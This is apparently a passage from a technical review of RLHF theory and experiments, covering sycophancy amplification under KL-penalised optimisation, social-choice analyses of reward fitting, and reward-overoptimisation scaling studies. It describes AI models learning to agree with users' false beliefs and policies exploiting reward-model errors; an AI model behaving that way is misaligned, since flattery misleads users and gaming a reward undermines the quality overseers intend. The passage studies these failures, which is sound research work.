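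With weak optimisation (large λ), w is approximately 1 + r/λ, so the direction of change depends only on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. As optimisation strengthens, the highest scores matter more and can reverse the direction, so average scores are not enough to predict the effect of strong optimisation. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 10. If the policy starts at 20% agreement, it rises to about 21% at λ = 10 but falls almost to zero at λ = 1. Conversely, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make a policy sycophantic even if the reward model favours corrections on average.

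A similar identity holds for best-of-N. Let U(y) be the share of reference answers that score no higher than y. If there are no ties, the change in a behaviour g is N·Cov_ref( g, U^(N−1) ), which again gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers as N grows. In the 20% example, the selected answer endorses the false belief whenever at least one of the N answers does, which happens 59% of the time for N = 4 and 97% for N = 16.

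*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) is an economic analysis that also treats RLHF as an exponential reweighting. Gans concludes that RLHF improves welfare when the objective is stable and matches what users want, but can amplify errors when the learned reward does not match true quality.

### From the raters' bias to the reward

Optimisation amplifies a preference for agreement only if the reward model already has one. Shapira and colleagues trace this preference back to the comparisons used to train the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second, log(P/(1−P)), where P is the probability that it does. Suppose one answer in each pair agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. With unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry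 model, the average learned reward for agreeing minus that for correcting equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. If this average is positive, weak optimisation increases sycophancy.

The average log-odds can be negative for a type of answer that wins most of its comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of its comparisons with correction, but its average log-odds is −0.09 because the log-odds for the bad answers are so far below zero. The learned reward is therefore slightly higher for correction.

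Real raters may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which case the reward model cannot reproduce their choices exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward still favours agreement if the raters' average log-odds in favour of agreement exceeds ε/(δ(1−δ)). Here ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs, and both the true and fitted probabilities for those pairs must lie between δ and 1−δ. For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to agreement winning about 56% of the time. Below the threshold, the fitted reward can favour correction even when the raters' average log-odds favours agreement, as they show with an example of four answers.

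The bias is towards whatever the user believes, so a reward model trained on data from equal numbers of users on both sides of a debate can still learn to favour agreeing with each of them. The bias may arise because raters like supportive answers, for which studies of raters provide separate evidence, or because raters share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that if the second cause matters, the bias should be worse when people rate answers to their own prompts than when strangers rate them.

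### A penalty that stops the increase

The best remedy would be unbiased comparisons, but these may be impossible to get. Shapira and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change to the optimised policy that keeps it from agreeing with a false belief more often than the reference policy does. Among all policies that satisfy this condition, the one closest in KL divergence to the original optimum is the optimal policy for a corrected reward. The correction subtracts from every agreeing answer the amount

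c = max{ 0, λ·log( m₁/m₀ ) }.

In the 20% example, m₁ = e^(1/λ) and m₀ = 1, so c = 1 for any λ. Subtracting 1 from the scores of the agreeing answers makes all scores equal, so the share of agreeing answers stays at 20%. Where the reward already favours correction, c = 0 and the reward doesn't change. The penalty is the same for all agreeing answers to a prompt, so the differences in reward between those answers stay the same.

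To use the penalty, the developer has to detect agreement automatically, including implied agreement, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector will learn to exploit its mistakes. The developer also needs to know in which training prompts the user is wrong, since penalising agreement with true beliefs would create a new fault. A separate c for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single constant, which prevents an increase on average. They did not train a model with either version, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

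### The test on public reward models

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer but said they were unsure, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 putting factual accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

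The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the correcting answers on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the rate was similar for all three reward models. A policy trained on such a reward would therefore learn to agree on a large minority of prompts.

The researchers next split the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement, and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model that had received only supervised training. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as predicted. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised one.

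The best-of-N result is somewhat predictable, because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the answers. It does show that score gaps measured on answers written to instructions carried over to answers that another model gave without those instructions. The 30–40% figure is less reliable. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and may differ in tone or length, which the team did not control for, so some of the gap may reflect style. Agreement was also not always a mistake, since in one prompt template the user suggests the correct answer, and in one sample prompt the user asks for the model's favourite colour. The figure may not apply to the much larger reward models that deployed systems often use.

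### Idealised training, and what changes with DPO

Most of these proofs describe training that has run to completion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent optimises its proxy to the limit, and Shapira and colleagues assume a policy that exactly solves the KL-penalised problem. To link raters to rewards, they also assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Real reward models learn from finite data and real training stops early, so the proofs indicate the direction of a change more reliably than its size. The theorem on hackability is an exception because it assumes nothing about how optimisation proceeds, but for the same reason it does not predict what a particular training run will do.

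DPO does not use a separate reward model. Under the same idealisations, where the policy can represent any distribution over answers and unlimited comparisons cover every pair, it still minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss as reward modelling and arrives at the same optimal policy. The covariance identity then holds for DPO too, and a bias among raters has the same effect.

The two methods are no longer equivalent when the policy is limited, as every real one is. A language model can't set the probability of each answer independently, because its parameters affect many answers at once. DPO can then fit only the rewards implied by policies the model can represent. If none of these matches the reward behind the raters' choices, the policy DPO learns depends on which pairs of answers the raters compared.

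Suppose the reference policy gives three answers, A, B and C, equally often, and their true rewards are 3, 0 and 1. Training can adjust only one number, θ, which multiplies the probability of A by e^(2θ) and that of B by e^θ before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. At λ = 1, DPO treats the resulting policy as if the rewards were 2θ, θ and 0, and no θ makes these match the true rewards.

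If each pair makes up a third of the comparisons, the best fit is θ ≈ 0.74. The policy then gives answer A 59% of the time, and its average true reward rises from 1.33 to 1.89. If 90% of the comparisons are between B and C, with 5% for each of the other pairs, the best fit is θ ≈ −0.53. C usually beats B, and this policy can favour C over B only by giving A less often. The share of A drops from 33% to 18%, and the average true reward falls below the reference policy's, to 1.05.

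The raters follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly in both cases, and more comparisons in the same proportions would not help. Given enough comparisons, a separate reward model that can score each answer independently would recover the true differences in reward from either dataset. Optimising the same limited policy on the learned reward with the KL penalty would then raise the true reward in both cases. Developers using DPO therefore have to consider which answers they ask raters to compare, as well as how accurate the raters are.

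## Proofs about combining the judgements of people who disagree

When raters want different things, there is no single true reward for a reward model to recover. Fitting one reward to everybody's comparisons still produces one ranking of the answers, so the fitting procedure must settle the disagreement somehow. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of voting and other ways of turning individual preferences into group decisions. Since about 2023, researchers have used its theorems to study how RLHF handles disagreement.

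### Reward fitting as a voting rule

Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the same prompt. Sixty rank A over B over C, and forty rank B over C over A. A beats each rival by 60 to 40, while B beats C by 100 to 0. A is therefore what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that wins a majority against every rival. But if a developer fits the Bradley–Terry model to these choices, with equally many comparisons of each pair, B comes first with a score of about 1.55, ahead of A with 1.24 and C with 0. The fitted model predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time.

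This follows from the condition for the best fit. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to an answer's score to zero gives, for every answer y,

average over y′ of σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) = average over y′ of P(y beats y′),

where y′ runs over the answers that y could meet in a comparison, including y itself as a tie. The right-hand side is the answer's average win rate in the data. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts, and it is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer. A higher average win rate therefore always means a higher score. Without the ties, which don't affect the order, A's average is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6, B's is (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7 and C's is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2.

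Ranking options by their average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the identity above to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) restates it for RLHF. That paper is about hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what they wanted from the answer. Casper and colleagues' example, in which an option that 40% of people prize gets the lower score, is a case of this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide spread can indicate disagreement.

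The Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers. In the example, B wins because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for compromise answers over polarising ones, and report the usual criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

An answer's average win rate also depends on its opponents. If C makes up less than a fifth of the answers the developer samples for comparison, A comes first instead of B. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so C's share can easily fall that low by accident. Adding three paraphrases of A to the three original answers makes C one candidate in six and puts A first, although no rater has changed their mind. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in 2025 that Bradley–Terry fitting is not robust to such near-copies, and that giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours repairs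 it, though the developer then has to decide how to measure closeness.

Cleaning the data can also change the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's choice before fitting. This turns the procedure into the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A now comes first.

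RLHF also respects pairwise majorities and picks the Condorcet winner if a single rater labels each pair, as Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025, according to Dong, Yu and Poupart's *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). With one label per pair, every win rate is 0 or 1, so an answer's average win rate just counts the contests it won, and the Borda and Copeland rules agree. But each of these majorities consists of one person. If a different random rater labels each pair in the 60–40 example, A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The guarantee therefore applies to majorities in the collected labels, which may differ from the population's majorities.

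### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Majority preferences can form a cycle even with unlimited data. Suppose a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Each rater's ranking is consistent, but a two-thirds majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a win rate of two thirds when two scores differ by log 2, or about 0.69. To match all three majorities, the score differences around the cycle would have to sum to about 2.08, but they always sum to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

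Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for turning any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy all three of these conditions: if everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group; the group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two; and no single person always gets their way. The Borda count violates the second condition, because A wins when C is left out, with 60% of raters preferring A to B, but B comes first when C is included.

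Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule for combining preferences uses only rankings, with no information about how strongly people feel, and that it must produce a ranking. The theorem therefore does not prove that every way of training a language model on diverse preferences must fail. A policy can give different answers with different probabilities, so it does not have to break a cycle at an arbitrary point.

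### Overruling a unanimous preference

If every rater has a consistent ranking and all of them prefer one answer to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred answer higher. This guarantee assumes that the reward model can score every answer independently. Real reward models calculate all scores from shared features, so the guarantee can fail for them.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's accuracy and its formality. All raters want accuracy, but 60% care more about formality and 40% care more about informality. In one kind of comparison, the first answer is one unit more formal and one unit less accurate than the second, and 60% choose it. In another, the first answer is three units less formal and one unit less accurate, and 40% choose it. With a weight a on accuracy and f on formality, the best fit solves −a + f = 0.405 and −a − 3f = −0.405, which gives f ≈ 0.2 and a ≈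 −0.2. The reward model gives accuracy a negative weight, although every rater wants it. If we add comparisons between answers that differ only by one unit of accuracy, the weight stays negative unless there are at least about 15 of these for every 100 of each other kind.

Ge and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). For the logistic loss and a wide range of other convex losses, there are features and raters for which a linear reward ranks one answer above another even though every rater prefers the second, and this can happen even when each rater has compared every pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer kinds of reward model. These are existence proofs, so they do not establish how often trained reward models overrule a consensus. Dong and colleagues report that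 Hollender and Kraiczy also found a partial remedy, a reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss that restores both unanimity and agreement with pairwise majorities.

Dong and colleagues show why richer features solve only part of the problem. They measure how much worse a reward predicts the raters' choices than a model given the true win rate of every pair, and split this excess loss exactly into two terms. Embedding loss arises when the features do not distinguish answers that raters treat differently. Agreement cost arises when the features distinguish the answers but no set of scores can reproduce the group's win rates, as when the group's preferences form a cycle.

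In the three-way cycle above, the excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison between different answers. If the features distinguish all three answers, all of this loss is agreement cost. If A and C have the same features, B appears to win half its comparisons against the merged pair, so equal scores fit perfectly and the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is then 0.057, so the total is the same in both cases.

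Dong and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that as the features become richer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. A reward model with richer features doesn't have to fit worse, because with unlimited data its last layer could give the extra features no weight. But in their experiments on synthetic data and three preference datasets, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. A richer reward model can therefore reduce errors from confusing different answers, but it cannot make a group with cyclic preferences consistent.

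### Average satisfaction and distortion

It is still unclear whether A or B should have won the 60–40 vote. One common view is that the group should get the answer with the highest average utility, where utility is a number for how much an answer satisfies a person. Rankings alone do not determine which answer that is. Suppose the sixty raters value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the forty value B at 1, C at 0.1 and A at 0. Average utility is then 0.94 for B and 0.6 for A, so B is better. If the sixty instead value B at 0.1, their ranking stays the same, but B's average drops to 0.46 and A is better.

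Raters' inconsistency helps distinguish these cases. If choice sharpness β is 4.6, a rater picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time. In the first case, the sixty raters barely care about the difference between A and B, so they pick A only 61% of the time, and B wins 63% of all comparisons. In the second case, A still wins 59% of comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much average utility a training method can lose when it has only such comparisons. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between answers according to a Bradley–Terry model based on those utilities. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all possible populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best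 average utility, while one with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half of it.

Some loss is unavoidable because the logistic function is nonlinear. If the probability of choosing an answer rose linearly with its utility, differences in average utility could be calculated from pooled win rates. But the logistic curve flattens out, so a very strong preference raises the win rate by less than in proportion to its strength.

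For example, suppose 2.3% of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 97.7% value that answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. With β = 4.6, every pair of answers splits the population evenly. The minority's favourite has an average utility of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for any other answer. If each person supplies a single comparison, the data look the same whichever answer is the favourite, so with many answers, any method will almost always fail to pick it.

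In general, no method that gets one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about β/2 when β is large and 2.34 when β = 4.6. If each person makes several comparisons, the same limit still applies to many methods, including standard RLHF, but a method that keeps track of who made which comparisons might do better.

A high distortion can correspond to a small loss. In the example, people could have had more than twice as much, but they lose only about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio also depends on where zero lies. If every answer were worth at least 0.5 to everybody, no method could have a distortion above 2. Distortion measures the worst case, so it does not predict what happens in a typical population.

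### The cost of staying near the reference policy

Without a KL constraint, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, which is about 5.5 at β = 4.6. They also prove that it is at least about β when β is large. The same bounds apply to DPO, which is equivalent to RLHF in their model, and to public leaderboards that rank language models by a Bradley–Terry fit.

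With a KL constraint, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In one example, β = 10 and there are three answers, D, E and F. One person in a thousand values E at 1 and the other answers at 0. Everybody else values F at 1, D at 0.1 and E at 0. The average utility is about 0.1 for D and 0.001 for E. If F makes up 99.9% of the answers sampled for comparison, D and E are nearly always compared with F. Most people almost never choose either of them over F, but the few who value E choose it. E therefore beats F about 0.10% of the time, while D beats F about 0.06% of the time. The fitted reward ranks E above D, although people shown both choose D 73% of the time.

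This error matters when the KL constraint stops the policy from moving to F, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. If the reference policy gives D and E about half the time each, and F so rarely that the constraint keeps it rare, RLHF moves almost all the probability from D to E. People then get about a hundredth of the utility they could have had. At β = 4.6, the same construction reduces utility by a factor of about six at most, so the exponential growth matters mainly for raters who rarely make mistakes. If the developer does not draw the two answers in each comparison independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large at any β.

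### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos and colleagues, 2024) proposes treating training as a game between two policies. The developer learns how often people prefer one answer to another, rather than fitting a score to each answer. Each policy gives an answer, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer that answer to the other policy's. The goal is an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

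Without a KL constraint, this method is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the original 60–40 example, the equilibrium policy always gives A, because A beats both rivals. In the three-way cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. No other policy can beat this mix more than half the time, whereas a policy that always gives the same answer loses to one of the others by two to one.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning attains the lowest distortion that any method could guarantee from one comparison per person, with or without a KL constraint. The proof brackets the logistic curve between straight lines. For a person with utilities u(y) and u(y′),

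P(y beats y′) − ½ ≤ β · ( u(y)/4 − ℓ·u(y′) ), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

Let y come from the Nash policy and y′ from the policy with the highest average utility within the same KL constraint. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy within that constraint, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average, and therefore so is the right-hand side. Rearranging shows that the highest average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the Nash policy's. This factor equals the lower bound and does not depend on which pairs the developer sampled.

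But Nash learning does not always beat RLHF. If the raters in the first version of the 60–40 example always picked the answer they valued more, Nash learning would choose A, with an average utility of 0.6, while the Borda count would choose B, with 0.94. Halpern and colleagues also warn that near-copies, even almost perfect ones, can change the result of maximal lotteries. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium, but in practice developers approximate it by training a policy against earlier versions of itself.

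### When the comparisons come from the reference policy

Gölz and colleagues' exponential example relies on comparing answers very different from the ones the reference policy gives. They left open what happens when the compared answers follow the same distribution as the reference policy's. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this for a version of RLHF that clips the learned rewards, limiting how extreme they can be.

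Let M be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability in the comparison data to its probability under the reference policy. In a regime of KL penalties that Oko and colleagues call representative, the distortion is of order β·M, up to logarithmic factors. If the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, the distortion is of order β, the best possible up to a constant factor. They conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch in the data and is not a basic property of RLHF.

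How reassuring this is depends on the size of M. If every answer's probability differs by at most a factor of 1,000 between the comparison data and the reference policy, M is only about 7. But the ratio applies to whole answers, so small differences accumulate over a long text. If each token (a word or part of a word) in a 500-token answer is 10% more likely in the comparison data than under the reference policy, the logarithm of the ratio is about 48. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of answers from supervised models like its reference policy, so its mismatch was probably modest. The mismatch may be much larger for a developer who reuses comparisons of other models' answers.

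The reply greatly weakens the argument that RLHF fails on average whenever people disagree. Nash learning still has a better constant, and its guarantee holds however the developer collects comparisons. The reply also gives a practical reason to collect comparisons of the reference policy's answers.

### Losses that follow other voting rules

Developers who want majorities to decide can also change the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs smooth losses intended to reproduce the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that overrules the fewest pairwise judgements. The ordinary logistic loss keeps growing as the model scores a losing answer further above the winner. The paper's soft Copeland loss levels off, so a large score difference counts about the same as a very large one. A small quadratic penalty stops the scores from growing without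 limit.

An and colleagues prove that for a single pair, the best score difference under this loss has the same sign as the majority preference. The same is true of the logistic loss, and the two losses diverge only when the same scores must fit several pairs. In the 60–40 example, a soft Copeland loss with a very small penalty puts A first. With more than two answers, though, minimising this loss means finding the ranking that goes against majorities with the smallest total margin of votes, which is Kemeny's criterion. Kemeny and Copeland both choose a Condorcet winner if one exists, but they can give different results when the majority preferences form a cycle.

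With a large quadratic penalty, the scores stay so close together that the loss is nearly linear over their range, and the ranking is again the Borda ranking. The voting rule therefore depends on both the settings and the form of the loss. A related review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), warns that soft constraints of this kind may fail silently.

### Raters who try to influence the result

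All these rules assume that raters report what they really prefer. A rater who knows how the developer will use the comparisons may have a reason not to. In the 60–40 example, suppose 21 of the sixty raters who like A best report C over B, although they prefer B. B's average win rate drops from 0.7 to 0.595, just below A's 0.6, so their favourite answer, A, comes first.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that other voting rules share this problem with the Borda count. If a deterministic rule can select any of three or more options and no single voter always decides the outcome, a voter can gain in some situation by misreporting their preferences. To exploit this, raters need some idea of what others will report, and paid contractors may have little reason to try. The risk is larger when users' feedback trains the model or when an organised group takes part.

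Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for strategyproof rules, under which nobody can gain by misreporting. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the deployed model chooses between two options at a time. Under these assumptions, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works as if each person chose a model behaviour from a menu that depends only on other people's reports.

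One such rule holds a separate vote on each choice the model will face and counts only which option each person prefers. People gain nothing by exaggerating, since the strength of their preference has no effect. Another is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their preferences throughout. Both rules are also unanimous, so if everybody has the same preferences, the model follows them. But both ignore how strongly people feel, so a nearly indifferent majority can outvote a minority that cares a great deal.

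Wojtowicz and colleagues study what happens once a developer has people's reported preferences, and leave aside how to estimate them from noisy labels. For estimation, they cite an approximately strategyproof method by Kleine Buening and colleagues. It takes a median of separate reward fits, which limits how far one dishonest rater can move the result.

### Proportional representation and other aims

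Random dictatorship gives each group influence in proportion to its size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, argue that proportional influence is a better aim than picking one winner. If 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% another, both RLHF and Nash learning without a KL penalty always give the first answer, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the result.

The KL penalty softens this effect, so how much the policy exaggerates a majority depends on the strength of optimisation as well as on the voting rule. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, the optimal policy at λ = 1 gives each as often as raters chose it. If raters split 60–40, the majority's answer appears 60% of the time at λ = 1 and 98% of the time at λ = 0.1.

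With three or more answers, pairwise win rates do not fully determine how many people rank each answer first. If half rank A over B over C and the other half the reverse, every pair splits 50 to 50. Every pair also splits 50 to 50 if half rank B over A over C and the other half the reverse, but then B is the first choice of half the people and A is nobody's. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the win rates. An answer's share cannot exceed its lowest win rate, because everybody who ranks it first prefers it to all others. In the 60–40 example, the limits are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. These add up to 100%, so each share must equal its limit, and a proportional policy would give A 60% of the time and B 40%.

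Kim and colleagues' algorithm guarantees each answer at least some fraction of its proportional share. It also limits how much a group can raise its favourite's probability by misreporting its preferences, so a group could make its favourite certain only if it included the whole population. An adjustable setting moves the policy towards the Condorcet winner where there is one. Proportionality seems reasonable for matters of taste but much less so for facts, because if 10% of raters believe something false, a proportional policy would repeat it a tenth of the time.

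The authors' recommendations thus depend on what they consider good for the group. Kim and colleagues want each group's first choice to appear in proportion to the group's size. An and colleagues leave the voting rule to the developer. Ge and colleagues test rewards against minimal requirements such as unanimity, which rule out some bad outcomes without defining the best one. Oko and colleagues use average utility, as do Gölz and colleagues, who call it necessary but not sufficient. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also adopts it, on the grounds that widely accepted axioms support it.

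John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for average utility in 1955. He proved that if a group's preferences satisfy the usual axioms for choice under uncertainty, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its preferences must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Adding utilities also requires a way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's, which Gölz and colleagues get by putting everyone's utilities on the same scale from 0 to 1.

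Average utility also doesn't depend on how satisfaction is distributed among people. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, is higher for the first answer. Other proposals, such as MaxMin-RLHF, maximise the satisfaction of the worst-off group. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average utility while limiting the harm to any person or group.

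A developer who pursues these more egalitarian aims needs more than one comparison from each person. With only one, a 50–50 split may mean that everyone is indifferent or that two camps have strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, under mild structural conditions. InstructGPT's raters already supplied several comparisons with each ranking, but standard fitting pools such comparisons without regard to who made them, which discards information that these methods need.

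## Experiments in which the true reward is known

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true reward of a policy's answers at many levels of optimisation. People cannot score enough answers for this; one experiment described below required scores for 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Researchers therefore replace people with a large reward model, called the gold model, and define its score as the true reward. They use the gold model to pick the better answer in each pair and train a smaller reward model on these choices. They then optimise a policy against the smaller model and score its answers with the gold model.

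Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the reward models that learned from it had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained the reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised policies with best-of-N and with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, to see what happens when the policy is unconstrained.

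### The shape of the curves

The learned reward kept rising, while the true reward rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. For best-of-N, they calculated the divergence as log N − (N−1)/N. Two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-N: R(d) = d·( a − b·d )

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·( a − b·log d )

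R is the gain in true reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold model's scores. The coefficient a describes the initial gain, and b describes how quickly it shrinks as optimisation continues. Both coefficients differ between the two methods.

Suppose a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for best-of-N. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and takes about 150 answers per prompt. The gain is 0.8 at the peak, falls to 0.53 with 60,000 answers, and would be zero with about 24 million. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·d. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the peak gain is 0.9 at d ≈ 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20.

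These coefficients are invented, but Gao and colleagues did find this contrast between the methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the reference policy than best-of-N did for the same gain, and it diverged further before the true reward fell. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted the true reward against the learned reward. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation under different methods.

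Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small changes to the policy.

Random errors in the reward model would not explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the learned reward is the sum of the true reward and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same variance. Optimisation would then raise the true reward by half as much as the learned reward, on average, however far it went. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons, where the reward model's errors are no longer independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues later came to a similar view after finding little sign of heavy-tailed errors.

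### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so the policy could move further before the true reward began to fall. The trend was smooth enough to predict the peak in true reward for a reward model of a given size. For reinforcement learning, the value of a hardly changed with reward model size.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data.

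They also compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher true reward and gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This was unexpected, because a more capable policy was thought likely to exploit the reward model sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, however.

The KL penalty had a surprisingly small effect. It stopped the policy earlier on the curve but did not raise the curve, so ending training sooner would have produced the same true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

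Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the effect of data with a much larger gold model. They began with a theory in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. Learning from M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers. If a share p of all answers is suitable for a given prompt, the average gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, cannot exceed

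√( 2·log(1 + 2pM) ),

which is roughly what one would expect from picking the best of all the suitable answers that appeared in the comparisons. A separate argument limits the gain to √2·d. The smaller of the two limits applies. With p = 1, increasing the data from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the first limit from 4.2 to 5.2, so a hundred times as much labelling raises the ceiling by less than a quarter.

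A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues applied best-of-N with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and also reweighted these answers by the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy. With both methods, the highest true reward was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). For the smallest reward model under best-of-N, this rule explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for a rule based on √M and 57.1% for one based on M. A rule based on log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence that returns diminish quickly than that the exact formula is right. The data grew only by adding new prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results do not measure the value of more comparisons per prompt.

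The theory explains why the true reward stops rising but not why it falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the limit, the reward model scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimising this score harder never lowers the true reward on average, so the fall must come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal one.

Results for generative reward models, which write out a judgement, are more tentative. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and type of judge, and measures the policies with an Elo rating based on a gold evaluator. Ratings were higher with larger policies and with larger judges. But the fit uses six coefficients for 16 data points, and the gold evaluator was also used to choose which training checkpoints to include.

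### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model can give high scores to answers that people would reject. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-N selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10 the answer was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With N = 100 it was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34, a clear case of overoptimisation. With N = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge, though few people would consider it a better answer. One riddle has little effect on an average over many prompts, but the same thing can happen whenever the gold model and the smaller reward model make the same mistake.

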